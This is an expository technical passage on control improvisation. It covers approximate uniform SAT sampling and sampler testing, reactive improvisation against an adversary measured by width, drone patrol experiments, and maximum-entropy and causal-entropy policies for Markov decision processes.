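Long parity constraints slow the solver, so UniGen applies them only to a set of variables that determines all the others. One benchmark formula had 486,193 variables, but 31 of them determined the rest. UniGen took about 13 minutes per sample on it, while an earlier sampler that used all the variables produced no samples in 20 hours.

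With a tolerance of 6, the guarantee allows one solution to be up to 49 times as likely as another, but the measured distribution was much more even. For a formula with 16,384 solutions, Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples and could hardly distinguish the results from those of an exactly uniform sampler.

UniGen gets its estimate from ApproxMC, a counter that also uses parity constraints to cut the solution set into cells. According to *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025), ApproxMC relies on a SAT solver with special support for parity constraints. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) traces ApproxMC's development since 2013, including better handling of parity constraints in the third and fourth versions and sparser constraints in the fifth. The seventh version is faster than the sixth, but its guarantee requires a tolerance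 above 1, so its estimate may be off by more than a factor of 2.

Counters now also handle formulas over fixed-width integers, which are common in software and hardware. *CSB* (2026) presents one that counted solutions approximately for 640 of 661 test problems and exactly for 418. The previous best approximate counter handled 111.

### What approximation costs an improviser

The hard constraint still holds exactly, because the SAT solver returns only traces that satisfy the formula. The probability bounds are harder to preserve, and simply using approximate counts in the general method can violate them by a wide margin.

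Fremont illustrates this with a problem in which all but one of the allowed traces are admissible. Suppose there are 1,000 allowed traces, and epsilon and rho are both 1/1,000. The uniform distribution satisfies every constraint. If the counter estimates 908 admissible traces instead of 999, the method computes an error probability of about 9.2% and assigns all of it to the one inadmissible trace, which is 92 times the permitted limit. With more traces, the same relative error in the count exceeds the limit by a larger factor.

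Fremont and colleagues avoid this by choosing between the two sets without counting. Their improviser samples almost uniformly from the admissible traces with probability 1 − epsilon, and from all allowed traces with probability epsilon. The soft constraint therefore also holds exactly. If the original problem is feasible, an admissible trace has probability at most rho from the first kind of draw and epsilon × rho from the second, before accounting for the sampler's tolerance. With that tolerance, the cap rises to at most rho(1 + epsilon)(1 + tau). The floor falls to lambda/(1 + tau) for admissible traces and to epsilon × lambda/(1 + tau) for the others.

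This guarantee holds only if the original problem is feasible, which the procedure doesn't check. The loss can also be large if the sampler has a high minimum tolerance. Chakraborty and colleagues prove UniGen's guarantee for tolerances above 1.71, but Fremont and colleagues give the threshold as 6.84. For the patrol drone, a tolerance of 1.71 would loosen the cap on each route from 1 in 1,950 to about 1 in 600, and a tolerance of 6.84 to about 1 in 207. An older algorithm allows smaller tolerances and can sample exactly uniformly, but Chakraborty and colleagues report that it doesn't scale beyond a few tens of variables.

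### Testing whether samplers are uniform

Hardware testers often prefer speed to a proof. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) describes CMSGen, a widely used SAT solver variant. CMSGen picks variables and their values at random, fills in the values those choices force, and returns the solution it reaches. Its designers call the output "uniform-like".

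A simplified version of this procedure shows where the bias comes from. The formula "x or y" has three solutions. The sampler picks a variable at random and sets it to true or false with equal probability. If the variable is false, the other must be true. If it is true, the other is still free, and the sampler sets it the same way. The two solutions with exactly one true variable have probability 3/8 each, and the solution with both true has probability 1/4.

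Nadel and colleagues run thousands of such searches at once on a graphics processor and discard any that reach a contradiction. Their sampler was on average 83 to 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen, depending on the benchmark set. Both samplers passed Barbarik, a statistical test of whether a sampler spreads its samples well enough, on every circuit the researchers tested.

Such a tester has to detect bias without seeing most of the solutions. With 2^100 solutions, even a uniform sampler would need around 10^15 draws before a repeat became likely, so counting how often each solution appears is impractical. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) compares a simple baseline with Barbarik2, a version for samplers that should favor some solutions according to specified weights. The baseline was faster on one small benchmark, taking 4 minutes while Barbarik2 took almost 2 hours, but on one of the hardest it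 would need about 155 years, compared with 11 hours for Barbarik2. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) presents a successor that needs exponentially fewer samples than Barbarik2.

*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) explains that Barbarik compares the sampler under test with a reference sampler, so its verdict is unreliable if the reference isn't uniform. The paper also notes that improvements to Barbarik led to CMSGen. Passing Barbarik is therefore weaker evidence for CMSGen than passing a test that played no part in its development. Passing also doesn't establish a cap on the probability of any particular trace. That may be acceptable for a hardware tester who wants many varied inputs, but a patrol that relies on the cap for its security needs a sampler proven to satisfy it.

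## Keeping the guarantees against an adversarial environment

The generators described so far choose a whole trace before the first move. That works for a patrol over an empty site, but some systems have to choose each action in response to what their surroundings have just done. A drone may share its airspace with another drone, for example, or a fuzz tester may have to wait for a server's reply before it sends the next packet. Fremont and Seshia extended control improvisation to such systems in 2018 and called the result reactive control improvisation.

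They treat the problem as a game. The system and an adversary take turns picking symbols, and together they build one trace of n symbols. The adversary stands for everything outside the system's control, whether or not it is hostile. A strategy is a policy that may depend on all the moves made so far. As before, I is the set of allowed traces and A is the set of admissible ones. An improvising strategy must meet three conditions, whatever strategy the adversary follows:

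- The trace is in I with probability 1.
- The trace is in A with probability at least 1 − epsilon.
- No trace has a probability above rho.

The system has to supply the randomness itself, because the cap must also hold against adversaries that always respond to the same moves in the same way.

This definition has no floor lambda. If the adversary has a choice between two moves, it can never make one of them, and the traces that need that move have probability 0. Fremont points out that a positive floor is therefore achievable only when the system has nothing to react to. In fuzz testing, a tester can still limit how often it repeats an exchange of packets, but it can't guarantee that every valid exchange has some chance of occurring, because the server may never send the replies that some exchanges need.

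### Width

Without an adversary, an improviser exists whenever I and A contain enough traces. With one, a large set may not help, because the adversary may be able to steer the game to a point where only one of its traces is still possible. Fremont and Seshia therefore replace the size of a set with its width, the number of different traces in the set that the system can keep possible whatever the adversary does. In symbols,

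W(X) = max over σ of min over τ of |X ∩ Π(σ, τ)|,

where σ is the system's strategy, τ is the adversary's, and Π(σ, τ) is the set of traces that have a nonzero probability when the two play each other.

A simple recursion computes the width by working backward from the end of the game:

- When the game is over, the width is 1 if the trace is in X and 0 otherwise.
- On the system's turn, the width is the sum of the widths after each possible move.
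- On the adversary's turn, the width is the smallest of the widths after each possible move.

The recursion adds the counts for the system's moves because the system can give every move some probability and so keep the continuations of all of them. On the adversary's turns it takes the minimum, since the adversary can choose whichever move leaves the fewest traces. If the adversary had no turns, only the sums would remain, and the recursion would count completions exactly as the random walk for automata does.

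In ordinary game theory, a position is winning if the player can force a win from it, which here means a width of at least 1. Width also counts the winning traces, but it does not identify them, and they may differ from one adversary to another.

Fremont and Seshia prove that an improvising strategy exists exactly when

W(I) ≥ 1/rho and W(A) ≥ (1 − epsilon)/rho.

These conditions are the same as those for the problem with no adversary and no floor, except that width replaces size. They are necessary for the same reason as before, but the argument now applies to the traces that remain possible against each adversary. Proving that they are also sufficient requires an algorithm that works whenever they hold, and this algorithm is harder to build than the two-list improviser.

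### The counter game

Fremont and Seshia illustrate the theorem with a counter that starts at 0. The system and the adversary alternate for four moves, and the system goes first. On each move, a player adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves the counter unchanged. The hard constraint is that the counter must stay between −2 and 2, even on the adversary's moves. The soft constraint is that it should end at 0 or above.

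Of the 81 sequences of four moves, 69 satisfy the hard constraint, and 44 of those also satisfy the soft one. If the system controlled all four moves, it could limit every trace's probability to 1/69. The table shows how much of this freedom remains when the adversary controls some of the moves. Each entry gives the width of I, with the width of A in parentheses.

| Moves left | Next to move | Counter at −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
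|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 1 | Adversary | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | System | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 3 | Adversary | – | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 1 (1) | – |
| 4 | System | – | – | 4 (1) | – | – |

With one move left and the counter at 2, the adversary can push it to 3, so both widths are 0. With two moves left and the counter at 0, all three of the system's moves are safe, so the width of I is 3. Of these moves, only adding 1 also ensures a final value of at least 0, so the width of A is 1. At the start of the game, W(I) is 4 and W(A) is 1.

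Suppose epsilon and rho are both 1/2. The theorem then requires W(I) to be at least 2 and W(A) to be at least 1. Both conditions hold, so a strategy exists. One such strategy is to flip a fair coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1 on the first move, then bring the counter back as close as possible to 1 after adding or to −1 after subtracting. The counter never leaves the permitted range, and it ends at 0 or above whenever the first move was to add.

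If rho is lowered to 1/3, W(A) would have to be at least 1.5, and no strategy exists. Traces that end at 0 or above must still have half of the probability, but some adversaries leave only one such trace, and giving it a probability of 1/2 would exceed the cap. With this cap, the system can't guarantee an error below 2/3. A cap below 1/4 is impossible at any error, because W(I) is only 4. The system therefore can't guarantee 16 different behaviors, even though 69 traces are allowed.

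### Why weighting by width can fail

Repeating the random walk for automata with widths as the weights can meet the soft constraint too rarely when there is an adversary. In the counter game, the widths of I after the moves plus, unchanged and minus are 1, 2 and 1, so the system would choose them with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an adversary that moves the counter away from 0, or down if it is at 0, the walk produces four traces with probability 1/4 each. Only one ends at 0 or above, so the walk meets the soft constraint a quarter of the time instead of half.

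The remedy is to give admissible traces more weight. Let alpha be the weight of each admissible trace and beta the weight of each other allowed trace. Fremont and Seshia make alpha as large as the cap permits, which is the smaller of rho and 1/W(A). The admissible traces then have a total probability of alpha·W(A), and the other W(I) − W(A) traces split the rest equally, which gives beta. If there are no traces of one kind, the weight for that kind is 0. In the counter game, alpha is 1/2 and beta is (1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6. Plus leaves one allowed trace, which is admissible, so plus has a weight of 1/2. Leaving the counter unchanged leaves two allowed but inadmissible traces, so it has a weight of 1/3. Minus leaves one such trace and has a weight of 1/6.

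This still isn't enough in every game, because an adversary can cause problems by giving the system more options than necessary. Fremont and Seshia give an example with epsilon and rho both equal to 1/3. The system starts by moving to X or Z. At X, the adversary either ends the game with an admissible trace or moves to Z. At Z, the system chooses between an admissible ending and one that is allowed but not admissible. The width of I is 3 and the width of A is 2, so an improvising strategy exists.

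Here alpha and beta are both 1/3. The walk goes to X with probability 1/3 and to Z with probability 2/3, and from Z it reaches each ending with probability 1/2. If the adversary ends the game at X, the three possible traces have probability 1/3 each, and two are admissible, as required. But if the adversary moves from X to Z, the system always arrives at Z and reaches the admissible ending with probability 1/2 instead of the required 2/3.

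Different weights can't solve this. Let p be the probability of starting with X, and let q be the probability of choosing the admissible ending at Z. If the adversary always moves from X to Z, the soft constraint requires q to be at least 2/3. If the adversary instead ends the game at X, the resulting trace has probability p, so the cap of 1/3 on each trace's probability requires p to be at most 1/3. The trace that goes straight to Z and ends admissibly then has probability (1 − p)q, which is at least 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and exceeds the cap.

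The argument assumes that q is the same however the system got to Z. A strategy with memory can use a different value for each route. If the system came through X, the strategy always takes the admissible ending, and if the system came directly, the strategy flips a coin. Each possible trace then has probability 1/3 against either adversary, and the admissible traces have a total probability of 2/3.

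Games this simple rarely require memory. According to Randour, strategies with neither memory nor randomness are sufficient in most games with a single objective. Reactive control improvisation requires memory because it combines the soft constraint with the cap. Either one can be met alongside the hard constraint without memory. Fremont observes that a walk weighted by the width of I meets the hard constraint and the cap, and that any strategy that always produces an admissible trace meets the hard and soft constraints.

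### Ignoring surplus traces

Fremont and Seshia's algorithm remembers how many traces it has planned for and ignores any others that the adversary makes available. It keeps two budgets, a for admissible traces and b for all allowed traces, and plays as follows:

1. Set a to W(A) and b to W(I).
2. On the system's turn, divide both budgets among the possible moves, so that no move gets more traces than the system can keep possible after it.
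3. Give each move the weight alpha·a + beta·(b − a), using that move's share of the budgets. Pick a move with probability proportional to its weight, and continue with its share.
4. On the adversary's turn, leave the budgets unchanged.

The adversary can't reduce the widths below the budgets, because the widths are already calculated for its worst move. After any other move, there may be extra traces, which the algorithm doesn't use. In the game with X and Z, a system that arrives through X has a budget of one admissible trace, so it ignores the inadmissible ending at Z.

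In the counter game, suppose the system leaves the counter unchanged on its first move. Its budgets are now 0 admissible traces and 2 allowed ones. If the adversary also leaves the counter at 0, three allowed traces are available. The algorithm drops one, for example the one that starts with minus, and chooses between the other two with equal probability. If it picks plus, the counter is at 1 and, whatever the adversary does, will end at 0 or above. The trace is therefore admissible, although the algorithm had budgeted for an inadmissible one. Differences of this kind can only make the error smaller than planned.

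The proof that no trace exceeds the cap uses the same cancellation as the random walk for automata. Let t be alpha·a + beta·(b − a) for the current budgets. It starts at 1. On the system's turn, the probability of a move is the value of t after the move divided by the current t. On the adversary's turn, t stays the same. Multiplying these fractions along a trace cancels everything except the final t. By then the budgets have shrunk to a single trace, so t is either alpha or beta, and neither is greater than rho. If the adversary also randomizes, the trace's probability is lower still.

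By a similar argument, admissible traces have total probability at least alpha·W(A). The error is therefore at most max(0, 1 − rho·W(A)), and no strategy can guarantee a smaller error.

A strategy can still do better than this against a particular adversary, but Fremont and Seshia show that no strategy does as well as possible against every adversary. In their example, the system chooses between Q and R, and the adversary then moves up or down. The trace is admissible only if the adversary moves up from Q or down from R. The system can avoid all errors by choosing Q against an adversary that always moves up, or R against one that always moves down, but it has to know which adversary it faces. An adversary that sees the system's choice before moving can always prevent an admissible trace, so the lowest error the system can guarantee is 1. The same difficulty arises when minimizing rho.

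A designer who considers the worst case too pessimistic could use a weaker criterion. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) studies admissible strategies for games in which the system tries to reach a target and the outcome has a numerical value. "Admissible" means something different here than it does for traces. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every adversary and better against some. Such strategies always exist in these games, even when no strategy can guarantee success, and they too can require memory. In the game with Q and R, choosing Q and choosing R are both admissible, so the criterion doesn't determine which to use.

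### How hard the problem is

For a deterministic automaton, the width depends only on the automaton's current state, the number of moves left and whose turn it is. A table like the one for the counter game is therefore all the algorithm needs, and filling it in takes polynomial time. The same method works for safety games, in which the system must avoid certain states, and reachability games, in which it must reach one, because both translate directly into automata.

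Robot designers often prefer to write specifications in linear temporal logic, which has operators for statements such as "the drone eventually visits every location" and "the drones never collide". For these specifications, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes every problem that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could instantly count the solutions of a formula, and computer scientists expect some problems in PSPACE to be much harder than those.

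The adversary makes the problem hard. A standard PSPACE-hard problem is to decide whether a formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that..." is true, where each variable is true or false. The formula can be treated as a game in which the system sets x and z, the adversary sets y, and the system wins if the rest of the formula is true. Temporal logic can express this game, so finding even one winning strategy is PSPACE-hard. Fremont and Seshia prove the same for nondeterministic automata, and the result carries over to context-free grammars and Boolean formulas.

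They also give an algorithm that uses only polynomial memory for all of these specifications. It explores the game one branch at a time, adding widths on the system's turns and taking the minimum on the adversary's, so it stores only the current branch and some partial results. In this sense, finding a winning strategy with as much randomness as possible is no harder than finding any winning strategy.

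The algorithm can still be slow, because that comparison is only about complexity classes. A game of 60 moves with four options each has about 10^36 branches. Fremont and Seshia think their method for temporal logic is unlikely to be practical without further refinement. They suggest adapting solvers for formulas like the one with x, y and z, which could also help when combining many simple rules makes an automaton too large.

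### Two drones on a grid

Fremont and Seshia tested the method for automata on a simulated patrol. Two drones start in opposite corners of a 7×7 grid and take turns moving one square at a time. One of them, the patrol drone, has 30 moves to visit four locations without colliding with the other. At least 75% of the time, it should visit each location exactly once.

Without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee this, because the second drone could park permanently on one of the four locations. Fremont and Seshia therefore assumed that it never enters those squares or the square at the center of the grid, from which it could block the way to the farthest location. They wrote this assumption into the hard specification. If the second drone enters a forbidden square, the automaton accepts the trace whatever happens next.

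The automaton for the hard constraint has to record both drones' positions, whose turn it is and which locations the patrol drone has visited. That makes 49 × 49 × 2 × 16 = 76,832 states, plus one for success and one for failure. According to Fremont's thesis, an unoptimized program on a laptop took 44 seconds to construct the improviser, which then needed less than a millisecond to choose all of a patrol's moves. Construction took about ten minutes for a 13×13 grid. Construction time grew in proportion to the number of moves, but much faster with the size of the grid.

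The smallest achievable rho was 2.2 × 10^−12, or about 1 in 450 billion. By the theorem, the patrol drone can keep at least 450 billion allowed traces possible, including at least 340 billion admissible ones, against any second drone that stays out of the forbidden squares. The cap applies to whole traces, so an observer might still predict something simpler, such as the order of the four visits.

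Fremont and Seshia simulated eight flights of a patrol drone, four against a drone that flew in a fixed loop and four against one that chased it. The patrol drone visited every location and avoided a collision in all eight. Its routes varied even against the looping drone, which behaved the same way each time. They also released the program with a mode in which a person steers the second drone.

The eight flights add little to the evidence for the guarantee on the grid, because the proof already covers every adversary there. They are more useful as a test of whether the plan works under simulated physics, where the drones moved continuously and strayed from the grid lines, which the proof doesn't model. Eight successful flights suggest that the grid was a reasonable approximation here, but they can't rule out rare collisions.

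### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers a fixed number of moves. Many synthesis tools handle tasks that go on forever, such as visiting a room repeatedly, but a cap on each trace's probability is a poor measure of randomness for those tasks. A system that flips a coin once a day forever gives every infinite sequence of results a probability of 0, and so does one that flips once a year.

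Splitting an endless patrol into finite ones works when the drone is alone, because it can finish each patrol at its base and start again. Fremont calls this only a heuristic when there is a second drone. That drone may be in a different place when the next patrol begins, and the new problem may have no solution from there.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the game. If the second drone enters a forbidden square, the hard constraint counts as satisfied even if the drones then collide. The model assumes that each move has a known effect and that the system can see everything the adversary does. A patrol drone with a limited view, or one that a gust of wind can push into the next square, would have to be modeled as a different kind of game. Fremont left games with hidden information or chance events to future work.

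Treating chance as an adversary is safe but can be very restrictive. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this with their test drone and delivery drone, which must never collide. If the delivery drone might turn around at any moment, the test drone has to keep clear of every path it could take, including very unlikely ones. This leaves little room for variety, so the tests reveal little about how the delivery drone normally behaves. They instead propose using probabilities where these can be estimated from data, and treating the rest of the environment as adversarial.

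## Maximum-entropy policies under constraints

When the environment is random, a cap on the probability of each trace may not force the agent to randomize. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this with an MDP in which one path has probability 1/n whatever the agent does, and no path can be more likely. No policy can meet a cap below 1/n, and every policy, even a deterministic one, meets a cap of 1/n or more. For example, if a drone's traces record the wind and there are 1,000 equally likely wind patterns, the drone satisfies a cap of 1 in 1,000 even if it reacts to each pattern in a fixed way.

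Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that the cap constrains behavior just as little in two earlier applications, because both apply it to traces that can be arbitrarily long. One is the lighting controller from *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications*, which notes that the probability of any particular trace goes to zero as traces get longer, so long enough traces satisfy any cap. The traces list the power used by three lamps every minute, and the model draws each reading at random from a distribution that depends on which lamps are on. These random readings could keep every trace's probability below the cap even if the lamps switched on and off at the same times every evening, a pattern that a burglar watching the house could see. The actual controller varies its timing, but only because it imitates a real household.

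The other application is a policy for when an automated car should change lanes. Ge and Murray, in *Voluntary lane-change policy synthesis with reactive control improvisation*, state that their traffic model satisfies the randomness condition automatically and that their controller meets it by construction. In their simulations, the car had an average of 4.83 chances to change lanes every ten minutes and took 0.93 of them. It skipped the others because the controller waits a random time between lane changes, and the cap had no effect on this.

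### Entropy and min-entropy

The usual alternative is to set a lower bound on entropy. Entropy averages the surprise of all outcomes, so a distribution can have high entropy and still be easy to guess, whereas a cap limits the probability of the most likely outcome. Suppose one route has probability 1/2 and 2^20 others, about a million, share the rest equally. The likely route has 1 bit of surprise and each of the others has 21, so the entropy is (1 + 21)/2 = 11 bits. The min-entropy is only 1 bit, because someone who always guesses the likely route is right half the time.

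Maximizing entropy can produce this distribution. If the common route is the only admissible one and the soft constraint requires an admissible route half the time, no distribution that satisfies the constraint has more entropy. With a cap of 1/4, the problem would have no solution, so the designer would learn that the requirements conflict.

An entropy requirement gives strong protection against guessing only if it is close to the maximum, which is 20 bits for these routes. To ensure that no route has a probability above 1/10, the designer must require about 18.5 bits of entropy. Lowering that cap to 1/1,000 takes 19.99 bits of entropy, whereas a min-entropy requirement of only 10 bits would ensure the same cap.

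The choice of measure matters less when nothing in the environment is random. Maximizing entropy then spreads probability evenly over the admissible traces and evenly over the others, as the two-list improviser does. In the three-bit example with a cap of 1/4, the improviser's distribution has an entropy of 2.25 bits, the maximum for any distribution that generates an admissible string with probability 3/4. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that in games without chance, every cap has a matching entropy threshold that allows exactly the same soft constraints.

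### Maximizing the entropy of an MDP

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, show how to find the most random policy that satisfies a temporal logic specification with at least a given probability. They measure the entropy of the whole sequence of states, which they calculate by adding up a contribution from each state:

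H = sum over states s of (expected number of visits to s) × (local entropy of s),

where the local entropy is the entropy of the next state.

The formula shows why choosing evenly among the available actions may not be the most random policy. Suppose an agent can either finish immediately or continue to a second choice between two endings. Flipping a fair coin each time gives 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 bits, because the agent reaches the second choice only half the time. Continuing with probability 2/3 instead gives 0.92 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.58 bits, the maximum for three paths. Each path then has probability 1/3, as it would in the random walk that counts completions.

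Optimizing the action probabilities directly is difficult, because they affect both the visits and the local entropies. Savas and colleagues instead use x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Adding these up over the actions gives v(s), the expected number of visits to s. Weighting them by the transition probabilities gives y(s, t), the expected number of moves from s to t. The entropy to maximize is then

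−sum over s and t of y(s, t) log2(y(s, t)/v(s)),

under these constraints:

- No x(s, a) is negative.
- The expected number of visits to each state equals the expected number of arrivals, plus one for the initial state.
- The agent reaches states where it can satisfy the specification with a total probability of at least 1 − epsilon.

The entropy is a concave function of these variables and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex program. Any local optimum is global, and standard solvers can get arbitrarily close to it in polynomial time. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/v(s). Savas and colleagues point out that in 2006 Paruchuri and colleagues had described a special case of this problem as non-convex.

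The specification can describe behavior that never ends, such as reaching a location and staying there. Savas and colleagues handle this by running the MDP alongside an automaton that reads infinite traces. Reactive control improvisation, by contrast, needs a fixed number of moves. But without a time limit, there may be no policy with the most entropy. Savas and colleagues prove that there are three cases and give a polynomial-time test to tell them apart:

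- The maximum is infinite if the agent can keep making random moves forever. A robot that picks one of two rooms at random every minute adds a bit each time.
- It is unbounded if the agent can stay somewhere as long as it likes and then leave, but can't keep making random moves forever. Suppose a robot waits at its base and leaves with probability d at each step. The entropy is 2 bits if d is 1/2, 4.7 bits if d is 1/10 and 8.1 bits if d is 1/100. It keeps growing as d approaches zero, but at zero the robot never leaves and the entropy is 0.
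- It is finite if the agent can't leave any set of states in which it could stay forever, and each of those states has only one possible next state.

In the unbounded example, all the entropy comes from the time of departure, so the robot could take the same route every time and still have as much entropy as the designer asks for. Most motion-planning problems have an infinite or unbounded maximum entropy because a robot can usually return to where it was. Savas and colleagues therefore limit the expected time to finish the task.

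In one test, a robot had to reach a target on a grid while avoiding forbidden squares, although it could slip sideways on each move. Reaching the target took at least 14 steps in expectation. With a limit of 14, the robot followed only the shortest paths, and with a limit of 60 it explored much more of the grid. Computing the two policies took 122 and 166 seconds, respectively.

Another test used five increasingly restrictive tasks, from reaching a target to visiting four places in a fixed order on the way. Each task had a limit of 33 expected steps, the minimum for the hardest one. Savas and colleagues calculated the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer who knew the robot's transition probabilities would need to follow its path. This number and the entropy both fell as the tasks became stricter. The number of questions was much lower for the two hardest tasks, which forced the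 robot along an S-shaped path with little time to spare.

The third test used a randomly generated MDP with 200 states, where the highest possible chance of success was 0.75. Accepting a lower chance made the paths harder to predict. At 0.5, the observer needed about twice as many questions for Savas and colleagues' policy as for a policy from one of Paruchuri and colleagues' methods. Another of Paruchuri and colleagues' methods, which maximizes only the randomness of the agent's actions, also did no better than Savas and colleagues' method. Savas and colleagues explain that their method also exploits randomness in the environment.

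### Counting only the agent's choices

Randomness from the environment helps a robot evade an observer, but it is less useful to a tester who wants the robot itself to vary its behavior. Suppose a drone can take a windy corridor, where gusts send it along one of eight equally likely paths, or a calm one, where it chooses between two. Maximizing the entropy of the path sends the drone into the windy corridor 80% of the time, and it makes no further choices there.

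Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by using causal entropy, which adds up the expected surprise of each of the agent's actions, given everything that came before it. Chance affects the total only by determining how often the agent faces each choice. In the corridor example, maximizing causal entropy sends the drone into the calm corridor two thirds of the time, giving 1.58 bits. The policy that prefers the windy corridor has a causal entropy of only 0.92 bits.

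The word "causal" means that the entropy of each action is conditioned only on information available when the action is chosen. Ordinary conditional entropy measures the uncertainty in the actions given the entire sequence of states, including later ones. If each action leads to a different square, the next state reveals which action the drone took, so ordinary conditional entropy is zero even for a drone that moves at random. An observer who has to predict the action in advance doesn't know the next state.

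Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this measure to define entropic reactive control improvisation. It keeps the hard and soft constraints of reactive control improvisation but replaces the cap with a minimum causal entropy. The policy must satisfy all three requirements whatever the adversary does.

The environment can combine adversarial choices with chance, including probabilities that the designer knows only roughly. For example, if a delivery drone turns around at a house with a probability between 1% and 2%, the adversary may choose any value in that range.

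The algorithm deals with the hard constraint first. It adds a step counter and the state of the specification's automaton to the model, so that no state can occur twice in a run. It then works backward from the end and removes every state from which the environment could violate the hard constraint, along with the transitions into those states. Since the constraint must hold with probability 1, the agent can't use an action that has any chance of leading to a removed state. Any policy on the remaining model satisfies the hard constraint, so the rest of the algorithm only has to balance satisfying the soft constraint against maximizing entropy.

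### Balancing success and entropy

If the environment has chance but no adversary, a parameter theta, called the rationality, sets this balance. The policy maximizes its causal entropy plus theta times its probability of success. There is exactly one such policy, and the soft Bellman equations, which also underlie entropy methods in reinforcement learning, find it by working backward:

1. At the end of a run, set V to theta for success and 0 for failure.
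2. For each action a in a state s, let Q(s, a) be the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Let V(s) be the natural logarithm of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over the available actions.
4. Take action a in state s with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The ordinary Bellman equations use the largest Q in the third step, so the policy always takes the best action. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of this maximum, and the equations approach the ordinary ones as theta grows. At theta = 0, the policy maximizes entropy alone. It chooses uniformly among the available actions only if every action leaves the same entropy for later. In the example with three paths, the equations give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this limit as a uniform choice, which is not true in general.

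Averaging V in the second step keeps the agent from overvaluing lucky outcomes. A method that spreads probability over whole paths, including their chance events, in effect uses the logarithm of the average of e^V. Suppose theta is 10 and the agent can choose between certain success and a gamble that succeeds one time in ten. The soft Bellman equations give the gamble a Q of 1 and a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while the other formula gives it a Q of 7.7 and a probability of 1 in 11. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that capping path probabilities in a random environment leads to this optimism, and so to less success for the same amount of randomness.

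In their simplest example, the agent chooses once between an action that succeeds and one that fails. It succeeds with probability e^theta/(1 + e^theta).

| Theta | Probability of success | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

These points lie on the Pareto front, the curve of combinations where the agent can't increase either success or entropy without reducing the other. To solve a problem, the algorithm must determine whether the required combination lies on or below this curve.

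The policy for theta = 2 solves any problem that requires a success probability of at most 0.88 and entropy of at most 0.53 bits. It also maximizes entropy plus twice the success probability, so a problem that requires a higher total has no solution. With entropy measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the maximum is ln(1 + e^2) = 2.13. A policy with a success probability of 0.9 and 0.5 bits of entropy would have a total of 0.35 + 1.8 = 2.15, so no such policy exists.

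The algorithm searches for a suitable theta as follows:

1. Compute the two ends of the front, for theta = 0 and for infinite theta.
2. Starting from theta = 1, keep doubling it until the entropy is no higher than the requirement.
3. Use binary search between the last two values until a point solves the problem or rules it out.

Suppose the policy must have a success probability of at least 0.9 and an entropy of at least 0.45 bits. The entropy is above 0.45 bits at theta = 2 and below it at theta = 4. The search then tries 3 and 2.5, which both give too little entropy. Next it tries 2.25, which meets both requirements with 0.905 success and 0.454 bits.

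The search needs few attempts, and each takes time proportional to the size of the model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that theta = 100 is already nearly optimal for success in practice. The search might never stop if the requirement lies exactly on the front, but changing the requirement slightly avoids this.

### Matching entropy against an adversary

An adversary can reduce either the agent's success or its entropy, so using the same theta throughout may give up success the agent could have had. Suppose the adversary moves first and leaves the agent either two actions or four, exactly one of which succeeds. With two actions, theta = 2 meets an entropy requirement of 0.53 bits and gives a 0.88 probability of success. With four, the same theta gives 1.32 bits, far more than required, but only a 0.71 probability of success.

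The solution is to increase theta when there is entropy to spare. With four actions, a theta of about 3.5 lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits and raises the chance of success to 0.92. The agent can therefore guarantee a 0.88 chance of success and 0.53 bits of entropy whatever the adversary does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this entropy matching. The agent initially assumes that the adversary will leave it as little entropy as possible. Whenever the adversary does something else, the agent uses the surplus to improve its chance of success. Fremont and Seshia's algorithm similarly ignores surplus traces.

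If any policy can guarantee a certain combination of success and entropy, an entropy-matching policy can too. To find such a policy, the algorithm approximates the Pareto front for every state, working backward from the end of the game. When it is the adversary's turn, the front contains only the combinations that the agent can guarantee whichever move the adversary makes. If the approximation is too coarse to give an answer, the algorithm halves the permitted error and starts again.

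Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the algorithm on the test drone and delivery drone, using grids from 4×4 to 7×7 and 6 to 18 time steps. The delivery drone visited four houses in a circuit and turned around at each with a probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of time steps.

A compressed representation kept the models small: an 8×8 grid with 18 time steps took 6,861 nodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put the uncompressed size at about 37,000, but the factors they list multiply to about 4.7 million, which would make the compression much greater.

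The experiments mainly measured speed and don't show how much the variety improved the tests. For simplicity, they also included collision avoidance in the soft constraint instead of the hard one, so the resulting policies do not rule out collisions.

### Entropy at each moment

An agent's position at a given moment can be easy to guess even when the entropy over its whole paths is high. An intruder who plans to enter a particular room at midnight needs to know only how likely the robot is to be there at that time. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies the entropy of the agent's distribution over states at each time step.

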